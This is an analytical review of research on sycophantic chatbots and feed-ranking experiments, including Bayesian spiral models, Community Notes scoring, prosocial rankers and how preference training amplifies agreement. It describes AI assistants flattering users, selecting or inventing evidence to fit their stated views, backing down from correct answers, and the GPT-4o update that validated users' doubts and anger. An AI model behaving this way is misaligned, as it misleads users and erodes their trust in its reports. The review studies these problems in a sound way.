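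Batista and Griffiths also show mathematically why confirming examples lead nowhere. Suppose that after the first evidence, d₀, a person gives each possible rule h a probability p(h | d₀). They state a guess, h*, choosing each rule as often as they think it is true. The chatbot replies with an example, d₁, that it picks as if h* were correct. The person does not know this and updates by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence:

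p(h | d₀, d₁) = p(d₁ | h) p(h | d₀) ÷ Σ p(d₁ | h′) p(h′ | d₀)

The sum in the denominator, taken over all possible rules h′, equals the probability that a chatbot that follows people's guesses will produce d₁. When we average over all the guesses and examples, the two cancel and leave p(h | d₀), which is what the person believed at the start. A large group of such people would therefore make no progress on average. But any one person who keeps the same guess will keep seeing examples that fit it and become steadily more certain.

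The puzzle was abstract, and participants had nothing at stake. GPT-5.1 may simply have taken each guess as a request for a matching example, which would be clumsy help rather than flattery. No group worked without a chatbot. Researchers who knew the answer supplied the random sequences, while an assistant often has to work with incomplete or disputed evidence.

### How a perfect reasoner can be misled

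Reports of "AI psychosis" describe people who became convinced of outlandish ideas during long conversations with chatbots. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) built a mathematical model to test whether this could happen even to someone who reasons perfectly. They mention almost 300 documented cases, but their own results come only from simulations.

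In the model, a user wants to know which of two claims is true, such as that a vaccine is safe or that it is not. The user starts out thinking both equally likely. In each round, the user states one of the claims as their opinion, with a probability equal to their current belief in it. The chatbot looks at two new pieces of evidence, each of which has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth, and reports one. The user then updates their belief by Bayes' rule. A conversation lasts 100 rounds and counts as a "catastrophic" spiral if the user at any point becomes at least 99% sure of the false claim.

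Each report changes the odds by a factor of 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5. To be 99% sure of the false claim, a user needs odds of 99 to 1, which takes at least 12 more reports for it than against it (1.5¹² is about 130). An impartial chatbot picks what to report at random, so 60% of its reports favour the truth and very few users ever become that sure of the false claim.

In a sycophantic reply, the chatbot reports whatever best supports the opinion the user has just stated, and invents it if necessary. When every reply is sycophantic, half of the simulated users become certain of the false claim, and which users do so depends on the opinion they happened to voice first. Even when only one reply in ten is sycophantic, users become certain of the false claim significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot.

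Forbidding the chatbot to invent evidence only partly solves the problem, because it can still choose which true evidence to present. The chance that at least one of the two pieces of evidence favours the false claim is 1 − 0.6² = 0.64. A user who voices the false claim can therefore hear true evidence for it 64% of the time, compared with 40% from an impartial chatbot.

Chandra and colleagues also simulated users who know that the chatbot may be sycophantic and try to work out how often it is. These users spiralled much less, but when up to about half of the replies were sycophantic, they still spiralled more than with an impartial chatbot. When the proportion was higher, they noticed the sycophancy and stopped trusting the chatbot. Sycophancy that selects true facts misled them more than sycophancy that invents evidence, probably because selection is harder to detect.

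These results depend on the model's assumptions. The simulated user has no source of information except the chatbot, treats every report as fresh evidence and, unless warned, believes the chatbot is impartial. A real user can ask a doctor or go for a run. The paper calls its ideal reasoner an upper limit on how robust people could be, which seems too strong, since a stubborn person who ignores the chatbot would never spiral. The model shows that people can be misled in this way without being foolish or ill, but it cannot show how often this happens.

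### Agreeable advice that still helped

None of these studies shows whether people are worse off with an ordinary, somewhat sycophantic assistant than with none, but Conlon and Schwardmann tested this directly. In their experiment, about 1,500 people each made ten of 30 mostly economic decisions, first saying which way they were leaning on each. The researchers then randomly assigned them to the ordinary chatbot, a more sycophantic one, or no chatbot.

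People who leaned in opposite directions ended up closer together with the ordinary chatbot than without one, even though it mostly supported whatever each person was inclined to do. If agreement pushed people further in the direction they were already going, they should have ended up further apart. Without a chatbot, their final choices differed by 1.03 standard deviations on average, and the ordinary chatbot reduced this gap by 0.22, or about a fifth. The estimated gap was smaller in 25 of the 30 tasks, though few of the individual results were clear. Only one task, which asked what people would pay for two bags of coffee, showed some sign of a larger gap.

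People also made better decisions on tasks with a correct answer, where their errors were 0.12 standard deviations smaller after talking to the ordinary chatbot. The improvement is small, but it goes against the idea that a sycophantic adviser must do harm.

The more sycophantic chatbot lost most of this benefit, leaving the gap between people with opposite leanings about the same as without a chatbot. It also seemed to reduce errors less than the ordinary version, though not reliably, while making people more certain they had chosen well. The number puzzle showed a similar but larger mismatch between confidence and accuracy.

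Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields to predict the results. Most (84.7%) correctly expected the ordinary chatbot to be sycophantic, and 82.3% expected it to drive people apart. Senior researchers predicted no better than junior ones. Only six people predicted both that the chatbot would bring choices closer together and that more sycophancy would work against this.

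One of the conversations suggests how an agreeable chatbot can still weaken people's inclinations. A participant was leaning towards taking on more paid counting jobs. The chatbot replied that this could increase their earnings, then warned that repetitive tasks can feel longer than expected. The participant had presumably already thought of the money, but perhaps not of the boredom. Most of the chatbot's points supported what people were inclined to do, but the others were more likely to be new to them.

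The data fit this explanation better than the alternatives. If flattery had made people suspicious, more of it should have pulled them back further, but it did the opposite. If the effect had come from having time to think, it should have been larger in tasks where people took longer, and it was not. Random noise would not have made people's choices more accurate. The share of supporting arguments also predicted the effect better than how agreeable or flattering the chatbot sounded.

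Whether it is good for people's choices to become more alike depends on the decision. People's tax estimates moved closer to the right number, which is good. But there is no right answer to how much money to give a stranger. People may have decided more wisely after hearing both sides, or their choices may have become more alike because they all heard the same few considerations from the same chatbot.

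### Why the results differ

These experiments contradict each other less than their titles suggest, because they compare different things.

| Experiment | What the assistant did | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues | Argued against a belief with facts | A chat about something else | Belief fell by 12 to 17 points out of 100 |
| Cheng and colleagues, live conversations | Took the user's side | An assistant that condemned the user | Users felt more in the right, by 1 point on a 7-point scale |
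| Batista and Griffiths | Chose examples in its usual way | Random examples of the real rule | 5.9% found the rule, against 29.5% |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Gave ordinary, fairly agreeable advice | No assistant | Opposite leanings ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Gave very agreeable advice | No assistant | No clear change |

Suppose the user worried about knee damage is 80% sure that running causes it. An ordinary assistant might lower this to 70%, a very agreeable one might leave it at 80%, and one that argues might lower it to 50%. With these invented numbers, a study comparing the ordinary assistant with no assistant would find a benefit, and a study comparing the agreeable assistant with the arguing one would find harm. Both findings would be correct because the studies make different comparisons. The ordinary assistant helps, but it still leaves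 the user 20 percentage points more certain than the arguing one does.

Cheng and colleagues suggest that uncritical support may leave people worse off than if they had never asked for advice. That could be true of quarrels, but their experiments could not test it because they had no group that went without advice. Conlon and Schwardmann included such a group and found that their chatbot's effect did not differ significantly between moral decisions and other decisions. But those moral decisions involved a few dollars, not something people had already done.

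The topic also determines how much an assistant can add. It can draw on tax rules and evidence about knees that most users don't know, so even a reply that leans their way may teach them something. In a quarrel, it has only the user's account, and if it accepts that account, it can add only approval. The important thing missing is the other person's view, which the supportive chatbot almost never brought up.

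The conspiracy dialogues failed only when the AI gave no counterevidence, and people solved the number puzzle more often when they saw examples that their own guess would not have produced. Together, these results suggest that new and relevant information matters more than whether the assistant agrees or argues. This is an interpretation of separate experiments, though, and a proper test would vary agreement and new information independently on the same topic. For now, a developer who counts how often an assistant disagrees is probably measuring the wrong thing, because disagreeing without giving a reason doesn't help the user.

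### What a conversation can do that a feed cannot

A feed can only show a physiotherapist's article to someone who believes that running ruins the knees, whereas an assistant can also ask why they believe it and answer their objections.

This may be why the conspiracy dialogues had such large effects. In the two main experiments, belief fell by 0.8 to 1.15 standard deviations, while most of the political news experiments found changes close to zero. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of conversation, because the dialogue experiments measured one specific belief immediately after eight minutes of argument about it, while the news experiments usually measured broad political opinions after weeks of scattered posts. But the effect of the dialogues was still there two months later, whereas the Fox viewers who had watched CNN had returned to their original views by then.

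The same abilities make a sycophantic assistant more dangerous than a one-sided feed. Few posts in a feed will fit a particular user's theory exactly, but an assistant can produce support for any version of it, answer each remaining doubt, and continue for as long as the user does.

Users can also argue with an assistant, which they can't really do with a feed. In the conspiracy dialogues, the researchers had told the model to keep trying to persuade people, so its instructions favoured holding its position for all three rounds. Ordinary assistants have no such instruction, and some retract a correct answer when the user just asks "Are you sure?" If an assistant explains that running doesn't seem to damage healthy knees and then backs down at the first objection, the user may become more confident in their original view because they seem to have won the argument.

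## What feeds ranked for common ground cost in use and satisfaction

An assistant that argues well can change what a user believes, but a company will hesitate to offer one if it drives users away. Researchers have gathered some evidence on this risk by re-ranking the feeds of thousands of people on real platforms and recording how long they stayed. Most of these experiments promoted posts that both sides could accept, or moved hostile posts out of sight, rather than confronting people with the other side's arguments. People used the platforms about as much as before, but some of the new feeds gave them a slightly worse experience, including the one designed to challenge their expectations.

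### Ranking by the less enthusiastic side

Bridging-based ranking favours items approved by people who usually disagree with each other. Suppose half of a site's readers are runners and the other half think running is bad for you. One post says that people who blame running for their sore knees are making excuses. Another advises people to increase their distance slowly and see a physiotherapist if a pain lasts. With invented approval rates:

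| Post | Runners | Non-runners | Average | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sore knees are an excuse" | 90% | 30% | 60% | 30% |
| "Build up slowly" | 55% | 55% | 55% | 55% |

Suppose one post has 90% approval from one side and 30% from the other, while a second post has 55% from both. A site that ranks by average approval puts the first post on top, 60 to 55, while a site that ranks by the lower of the two figures puts the second on top, 55 to 30. Under the second rule, more approval from the side that already likes a post better doesn't raise its rank, so the author has to win over some of the other side.

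Systems that researchers call "bridging" measure approval in different ways. Some count real votes, and others ask a language model to guess what each side would think. Some look for signs of a constructive tone, which is a looser use of the term "bridging". A result about one kind of system may not apply to another.

### How Community Notes allows for raters' viewpoints

The best-known bridging system that uses real votes is Community Notes on X, originally called Birdwatch. Users write short notes about posts they consider misleading, and other users rate the notes as helpful or not. A note appears under the post for everyone only if it scores highly enough. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) describes how the scoring worked when Twitter introduced it. An earlier version accepted any note that at least 84% of its raters called helpful, which is a poor test if most of the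 raters come from the same side.

The newer method predicts how each rater u will rate each note n, where 1 means helpful and 0 means unhelpful:

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ · fₙ

Here μ is the general level of ratings, iᵤ is how generous this rater tends to be, and iₙ is how helpful people find this note whatever their viewpoint. The last term, fᵤ · fₙ, is the match between the rater's viewpoint and the note's. It is positive if they lean the same way and negative if they lean opposite ways. The model infers viewpoints from patterns in the ratings, without labels for who is liberal or conservative. The note's score is iₙ alone, and the note appears if that score is at least 0.40.

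Suppose 90 of a note's 100 raters are on one side and 10 on the other. If 90% of the larger group and 30% of the smaller one call it helpful, that makes 81 + 3 = 84 helpful ratings. A second note also gets 84%, but equally from both groups. The old rule accepts both. Now let the general level be 0.25, make all the raters equally generous, and give the two sides viewpoints of +1 and −1. The model accounts for the ratings like this:

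| Note | Larger group | Smaller group | Note's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided appeal | 0.25 + 0.35 + 0.30 = 0.90 | 0.25 + 0.35 − 0.30 = 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Even appeal | 0.25 + 0.59 + 0 = 0.84 | 0.25 + 0.59 + 0 = 0.84 | 0.59 |

Only the second note appears. (The real calculation also penalises large terms, and it penalises the note's own term five times as heavily as the viewpoint terms. The model therefore explains a rating by viewpoint where it can, and credits the note only with what is left.)

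This differs from taking the lower of two approval rates. If equal numbers of people from each side rated the two posts about running as if they were notes, the one-sided post would still rank higher, at 0.35 to the other's 0.30, although neither would score high enough to appear. The method mainly stops a large group of like-minded raters from outvoting everyone else.

Wojcik and colleagues, who all worked at Twitter, tested the notes in surveys of its users. In the first comparison, people who saw a note chosen by the new kind of method were 41% less likely to agree with the misleading tweet than people who saw no note, compared with 22% for notes chosen by the old rule. In a later, larger survey, the reduction was 26% for the new method. The effect did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans, which fits the fact-checking experiments in which corrections worked across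 parties. The new method also chose notes that more people found helpful, by about 3 percentage points among Democrats and 10 among Republicans.

### Five rankers on three platforms

Community Notes adds a comment to a post without changing the rest of the feed. The largest test of changing the feed itself comes from Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. They recruited 9,386 Americans who used Facebook, Reddit or X on a desktop computer and installed a browser extension. From September 2024 to February 2025, the extension sent the first batch of posts on each page, usually about 50, to the researchers' server, which could reorder, remove or add posts before the person saw them. A control group kept the platform's own order. Everyone else got one of five rankers, three of which came from a competition between research teams:

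- **Uprank Bridging** moved posts and comments up if software detected qualities such as compassion, curiosity or reasoning.
- **Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic** did the same and also moved down insults, threats and moral outrage.
- **Diverse Approval** replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both average Democrats and average Republicans to find valuable, interesting and engaging.
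- **Challenging Stereotypes** replaced the most political fifth of the feed with surprising posts, such as a well-known liberal expressing doubts about immigration.
- **Add News** inserted stories from 95 reliable outlets with varied politics, up to 15% of the feed.

Only Diverse Approval is close to bridging in the strict sense, because it scored each post by the lower of the two parties' expected ratings. But a language model estimated these ratings, and the team did not systematically check them against real people's opinions.

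The researchers had planned to judge the five rankers together. Across all five, an index of affective polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations relative to the control group. The index combines how warmly people feel towards each party with how comfortable they are having friends from each. On a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), the gap between people's feelings for the two parties shrank by about 1.5 degrees, from an average of about 40. Taken alone, this second result falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

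The paper describes people as feeling warmer towards the other party and cooler towards their own. Neither change was significant on its own, but they were about the same size, so roughly half of the reduction may come from people liking their own party less. Trust in other people rose slightly. The paper reports no significant effect on empathy for the other party, well-being, support for political violence or knowledge of the news, which even Add News did not improve.

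The new rankers had little effect on how much time people spent on the platforms. Counting only desktop use, people spent about five and a half minutes a day on Facebook, three on X and just under two on Reddit. The new rankers reduced this by 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 on Reddit, and increased it by 19 on X. Total time fell by 11 seconds, or about 2%, which could be due to chance.

The rankers differed more than these averages suggest. The table compares each with the control group, and asterisks mark statistically significant results. "Reactions" are likes, shares and similar actions on all three platforms.

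| Ranker | Affective polarization (standard deviations) | Reported experience (standard deviations) | Minutes a day on X | Reactions a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | +0.15 | +0.05 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | +0.48* | +0.19 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | −0.51* | −0.55* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | +0.36* | +0.64* |
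| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | +0.19 | −0.08 |

The rankers' effects on polarization differed too little to show which worked best. But the ranker closest to true bridging had the smallest estimated effect and reduced time on X by half a minute a day. The experiment is therefore better evidence for hiding hostility and adding news than for ranking by approval from both sides.

The average increase of 19 seconds on X also needs some caution, because it seems to describe mainly the two Uprank rankers. On all three platforms, the time estimates for the five rankers together almost exactly match those for the Uprank rankers alone. A simple average of the five separate results for X would be an increase of about 8 seconds. The discrepancy may be an error or a side effect of the statistical model.

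Nobody knows why people stayed longer on X. Stafford, in *Another algorithm is possible*, suggests that X had tuned its feed so far towards infuriating people that a calmer one came as a relief. That is plausible for the ranker that moved toxic posts down, but it doesn't explain why people left sooner when Diverse Approval replaced their political posts with ones meant to appeal to both parties. They may have been a little bored by posts that nobody objects to.

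Still, several rankers increased time on X, so people do not always spend the most time on a platform's existing feed. Stray and colleagues conclude that reducing polarization need not conflict with a platform's business. They expect larger effects if a platform adopted such a ranker, because it would also cover phones and would encourage politicians and journalists to write differently. These expectations are reasonable, but the experiment could not test them.

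### Why the experience got worse

Across the five rankers, people's reported experience fell by 0.038 standard deviations. Most of the decline came from Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Challenging Stereotypes is the closest of the five to an assistant that disagrees. It looked for posts that clash with what people expect of each party, including posts where a user would probably trust the source but disagree with the message.

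The decline of 0.064 standard deviations was small, enough to move a typical user from the middle of a group of 100 to about three places lower. The index behind it is based on questions about whether, in the past two weeks, people had a meaningful connection with others, learned something useful, saw something that affected them negatively, or saw content they considered bad for the world. It doesn't include whether they enjoyed themselves. Someone who reads an accurate report about a war could truthfully say yes to the last two questions. Binst and Smets had the same problem with the lawyer who, when asked about his feed, thought about the news in it.

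Stray offers two further explanations in Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*. The team had not refined the rankers by testing them on users, and more news about the other party may be depressing. The paper adds that the inserted posts came from accounts people did not follow and may have pushed out posts they valued. However, Diverse Approval also replaced political posts with posts from a central pool, and people reported an experience that was hardly any worse. This suggests that the content Add News and Challenging Stereotypes showed people also contributed to the problem.

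Reaction counts are a misleading measure of people's experience with these feeds. People reacted about 11% more often with Challenging Stereotypes, although their experience got worse. They reacted about 9% less often with Diverse Approval, but their reported experience did not change significantly. A company that judged the feeds by reaction counts would prefer Challenging Stereotypes, the one people liked less. Some of the extra reactions may have been objections, in which case counting them has the same problem as a formula that rewards angry replies.

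### Removing hostility or turning the ranking off

Ranking for engagement can promote hostility. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* found that Twitter's algorithm amplified posts attacking the other political side, and that the posts it selected made readers feel worse about that side. A platform could therefore try to reduce hostility without looking for common ground.

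*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) tested this on X during the 2024 election campaign. The researchers used a language model to score political posts for eight features, such as contempt for the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between parties. A post with at least four of these counted as hostile, and about one post in ten did. After three days of normal use, the researchers spent a week moving hostile posts far down some people's feeds and adding more to other people's. Each group had its own control group, and 1,256 people completed the experiment.

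People who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group, while those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. The people who saw fewer also reported less anger and sadness while using X, though this difference had disappeared in the survey afterwards.

The first version of the paper found no significant change in time spent, reposts or likes. The version published in *Science* in 2025, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, seems to have found a modest drop in use. According to ScienceBlog, people with the calmer feed spent somewhat less time on X and saw and liked fewer posts, but engaged with what they saw at slightly higher rates. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* also reports less time and fewer likes. In the longer experiment, by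 contrast, the ranker that moved toxic posts down increased time on X. The methods and samples differed, so removing hostility does not reliably raise or lower use.

A platform can also show posts in chronological order instead of ranking them by predicted engagement. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned X users to either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. They analysed 4,965 people, including previous users of each feed.

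Among people used to the chronological feed, turning the algorithm on raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations. It also moved their opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Among people used to the algorithm, turning it off reduced engagement by only 0.06 standard deviations, which could be due to chance, and did not change their opinions. Affective polarization did not change significantly in either direction.

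The asymmetry probably arises because the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was turned off. This supports Nyhan and colleagues' warning that adding like-minded content to a Facebook feed might have an effect even though reducing it did not. Similarly, a user who has spent a year with a flattering assistant may keep the opinions it supported even after the developer makes it more critical.

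### Enjoying the feed more than the posts

Bluesky, a smaller network similar to X, lets outsiders build their own feeds, so researchers can test a ranking system there without a company's help. Northwestern University (2026) describes an experiment by William Brady and colleagues with 2,000 Democrats and Republicans, who each used one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. One feed ranked posts for engagement and another showed them chronologically. The third gave less weight to extreme political users, reduced toxic posts and promoted constructive ones.

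According to Giglietto's summary of *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, after the election the engagement feed contained up to 79% more moral outrage than the chronological one, and people enjoyed Bluesky less. The feed that toned down extreme users maintained or improved enjoyment of Bluesky, although people rated the feed's content as slightly less enjoyable. Perhaps people find a single outrageous post entertaining but enjoy Bluesky less when they see many of them.

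If the same is true of assistants, ratings of single answers could poorly predict how people feel about the assistant as a whole. A user might rate each correction poorly and still prefer an assistant that sometimes corrects them. The Bluesky result makes this worth testing, but it concerns reduced hostility, not added disagreement.

In MediaCat's *Study: Taking the megaphone away from social-media loudmouths*, Brady argues that the supposed trade-off between removing divisive content and keeping users "may be overstated". The experiment supports this only in part, because the researchers built the engagement feed themselves. A company with years of data on its users could probably build one that people would be more reluctant to leave and that a common-ground feed would find harder to beat.

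### How large the effects are

The experiments that measured feelings in degrees can be compared directly, although they did not all measure the same feeling. Stray and colleagues report the last two figures in the table, one from Levy's experiment with news subscriptions on Facebook and one from a review of other attempts to reduce polarization.

| Experiment | What changed | Effect in degrees, out of 100 | Feeling measured |
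|---|---|---|---|
| Stray and colleagues | New rankers, for about three to four months before the last survey | 1.5 less polarized | Gap between the two parties |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Fewer hostile posts, for a week | 2.1 warmer | Towards the other party |
| Piccardi and colleagues | More hostile posts, for a week | 2.5 colder | Towards the other party |
| Levy | Subscriptions to outlets from the other side | 1.0 less polarized | Gap between the two parties |
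| Average of earlier attempts | Mostly single sessions | 5.4 less polarized | Varied |

The rankers narrowed the gap between the parties by 1.5 degrees, less than 4% of the experiment's average gap of about 40 degrees. Stray and colleagues point out that the gap in America has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year, so 1.5 degrees would undo two and a half years of growth. The arithmetic is correct, but the comparison makes the effect sound larger than it is. Single sessions have larger effects on average, but these tend to fade, while a platform can keep a new ranker indefinitely.

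Piccardi and colleagues' result may not be larger than Stray and colleagues', though it looks larger, because it covers only feelings towards the other party. If the same people also came to feel warmer towards their own party, the gap between their feelings towards the two parties would have shrunk by less than 2.1 degrees.

Brady and colleagues found no significant change in hostility with their redesigned feed, but their experiment could have missed effects of the size in the table. According to Giglietto, Brady's team designed it to detect effects of 0.2 standard deviations. A referee had warned in Nature's *Peer Review File* that effects in this field are much smaller, citing Levy's experiment, which needed more than 17,000 people to detect effects of 0.03 to 0.06.

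None of these figures measures whether anyone's beliefs became more accurate, which matters more for an assistant that has to correct mistakes.

### The feed that people found most insightful

In *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form* (2026), Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen compared how accurate people's beliefs became with how much they liked what they read. They first had 500 Americans, half liberal and half conservative, vote on 72 short posts about six topics. Another 1,000 people then stated their beliefs on those topics before and after reading a feed of three posts.

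The researchers used the first group's votes to build five feeds. One was random, and one showed the posts that got the most votes of any kind. A personalised feed showed posts that the reader's own political side approved of, and a bridging feed showed posts that both sides approved of. An "intelligence-based" feed showed posts that the researchers expected to make the group's judgements more accurate.

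The personalised feed left people with more polarized and less accurate beliefs than any other feed. But people also rated its posts favourably, and University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized* reports that they found them more "insightful". If the researchers had chosen a feed by asking readers which posts taught them the most, they might well have chosen the one that misled readers. Similarly, Hall and Hart's finding that people felt they learned more from a challenging chatbot may not mean that they did learn more.

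The bridging feed brought liberals and conservatives closer together in some cases. The intelligence-based feed made their factual judgements more accurate than the random and engagement feeds did. Neither result is strong, because the paper describes the support for both approaches as partial and people read only three posts. But the results suggest that a developer who wants accuracy should aim for it directly rather than expect it to follow from agreement.

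### What approval from both sides can tell an assistant

Encouragingly for assistants, engagement and social benefit do not always conflict, so a developer cannot assume that a less flattering assistant will lose users just because the current one is popular. But the feed changes, like the background videos on YouTube, were harder to notice than a correction from an assistant would be. In Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, 74% of people noticed no effect on their experience of X.

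The ranker in Challenging Stereotypes changed about a fifth of a feed that people looked at for a few minutes a day, and the posts surprised people without contradicting anything they had just said. Even so, their reported experience got slightly worse. Direct corrections would probably bother people more, so this result is closer to a lower limit on their dissatisfaction than to a forecast of it. However, a correction can also be useful in a way that a surprising headline is not.

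A developer could apply the bridging rule to an assistant by giving each answer the score from whichever of two groups of raters liked it less. This makes sense for questions about contested values. Suppose a user asks whether their town should close a road to cars every Sunday so people can run on it. No fact settles how much runners' pleasure matters compared with drivers' convenience, so an answer that both groups consider fair is a reasonable aim.

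The same rule works badly when one group is mistaken. Suppose half of the raters believe that running ruins the knees, and they judge two replies to a user who says so:

| Reply | Raters who share the belief | Other raters | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Running doesn't seem to damage healthy knees" | 35% | 90% | 35% |
| "Everyone's knees are different, so do what feels right" | 60% | 60% | 60% |

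The correction would have the higher average approval, 62.5 to 60, but the bridging rule selects the vague reply. An assistant trained this way would learn to avoid saying anything a large group does not want to hear. It would be flattering two groups at once, which is harder to recognise than flattering one. The rule also does not protect against a mistake that both groups share. If most runners and most non-runners believe a supplement protects the knees, an answer recommending it will score well whether or not it works.

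Community Notes shows that approval from both sides can still be useful for factual claims. Its raters judge whether a note helps them understand a post, and people with opposing politics may recognise the same good source. Surviving scrutiny from people who would like a claim to be false is some evidence in its favour. But Wojcik and colleagues counted a note as informative if it made readers less likely to agree with the tweet, so a persuasive but mistaken note could also count.

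The method can also withhold a correct note if one side strongly dislikes it. With the same invented settings as before, a note that 95% of one side and 20% of the other find helpful scores 0.325 and does not appear. X can accept that loss because the post just stays without a note. An assistant has to give the user an answer, and if it leaves out the correction, the user may assume it agrees.

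## How to train an assistant to disagree when the evidence warrants it

An assistant trained on approval can learn to leave users' false beliefs uncorrected, even when the approval comes from people who usually disagree with each other. Training can also turn a slight preference for agreement into a strong habit. A developer who wants the assistant to correct users has to reward it for disputing wrong claims and accepting right ones. This is harder than counting approval, because someone has to determine which claims are wrong.

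### From a slight preference to a strong habit

Imagine that raters compare two replies to the user who believes that running ruins the knees. One reply agrees and the other corrects the belief, and the raters choose the agreeing one 60% of the time. Many reward models use the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns the difference between two scores into the chance that a rater picks one reply over the other:

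chance of picking the agreeing reply = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−difference in score))

For this chance to be 0.6, the difference has to be ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4), or about 0.41. Training then makes high-scoring replies more likely. Shapira and colleagues give the formula for where the usual method ends up if it works perfectly:

new probability of a reply ∝ old probability × e^(β × score)

Here β (beta) is the strength of training, and a higher β lets the assistant move further from the original model. If β is 10 (equivalent to dividing the score by 0.1), training multiplies the odds of the agreeing reply by e^4.05, or about 58. An assistant that agreed half the time before training agrees about 98% of the time afterward. The table shows other cases, all starting from even odds.

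| Raters who pick the agreeing reply | Agreement after training, β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 12% | 2% |
| 52% | 52% | 60% | 69% |
| 55% | 55% | 73% | 88% |
| 60% | 60% | 88% | 98% |

The top row is encouraging, because the same process would make the assistant correct people almost every time if raters slightly preferred corrections.

The calculation assumes that all agreeing replies have one score and all corrections another, that the reward model has learned the raters' preferences exactly, and that training reaches its theoretical end point. Real training doesn't fully meet any of these conditions. The result also depends on how often the assistant agreed before training. An assistant that agreed only once in a thousand replies would still agree only about 5% of the time at β = 10.

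When corrections vary in quality, one good kind can change the outcome. Suppose the model writes ten kinds of correction equally often. Nine lose to the agreeing reply 60% of the time, but the tenth explains the evidence so clearly and kindly that it wins 90% of the time. Agreement still wins 55% of all comparisons, yet at β = 10 the formula gives nearly all the probability to the tenth kind of correction. Developers may therefore make more progress by finding corrections that people like than by trying to remove every bias from the ratings. The same arithmetic also favours an unusually charming piece of flattery.

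Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models score agreement above correction, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each question, they scored 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. The researchers then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of replies grew, agreement became more common on the questions where it had scored higher on average and less common on the others.

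*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, a 2023 paper by Sharma and colleagues, found that raters tend to prefer answers that match the user's views. It also found sycophancy in several assistants then in use. Shapira and colleagues report that the raters' preference remained even after the paper accounted for truthfulness and other qualities.

Shapira and colleagues suspect that this bias is strongest when the person who asked the question also rates the answers, because someone with a mistaken belief may take a correction for an error. They have not tested this, but the possibility is a good reason to be careful with thumbs-up ratings, which come from the person who asked.

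### The thumbs-up signal in GPT-4o

OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o on 24 April 2025 and started withdrawing it four days later. The company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that, besides flattering users, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update changed several things, including memory and the use of fresher data, and added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

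For example, the main signal might score a correction 0.3 points above agreement, while the thumbs-up signal scores agreement 0.4 points above a correction. With β at 10, an assistant that starts from even odds and is trained on the main signal alone ends up agreeing about 5% of the time. If the developer simply adds the second signal to the first, agreement leads by 0.1 points and the figure rises to 73%, even though the main signal still favours the correction as much as before.

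OpenAI's tests did not catch the sycophancy. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests used to decide on the launch tracked sycophancy. The company went ahead because of the users' positive signals and later described this as "the wrong call". A trial that measures whether users are pleased has the same bias as the training, so it is a poor way to detect sycophancy.

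This is the company's own early assessment, and it includes no estimate of how much each change contributed. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, who considers it risky to include thumbs-up data at all. That may be too cautious for thumbs-down ratings, which usually mean that something went wrong, as OpenAI points out. A developer could use thumbs-down ratings to choose answers for experts to inspect, without rewarding the assistant for avoiding those ratings.

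### What models learn before anyone rates them

Sycophancy can also arise before preference training, the stage that uses ratings. Developers first train a model on a huge amount of text and then fine-tune it on example conversations. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy after each stage in three small open models, using three benchmarks. After fine-tuning on example conversations, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference training. Across the nine combinations of model and benchmark, preference training raised the score in four, by an average of 4.2 percentage points, lowered it in four and left it unchanged in one.

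The last stage of training for one of these models, OLMo 3, rewarded answers that a program can check. During that stage, the model's agreement with users' opinions rose from 82% to 94%. Rewarding correct answers in one area evidently does not guarantee independence from users' opinions in another.

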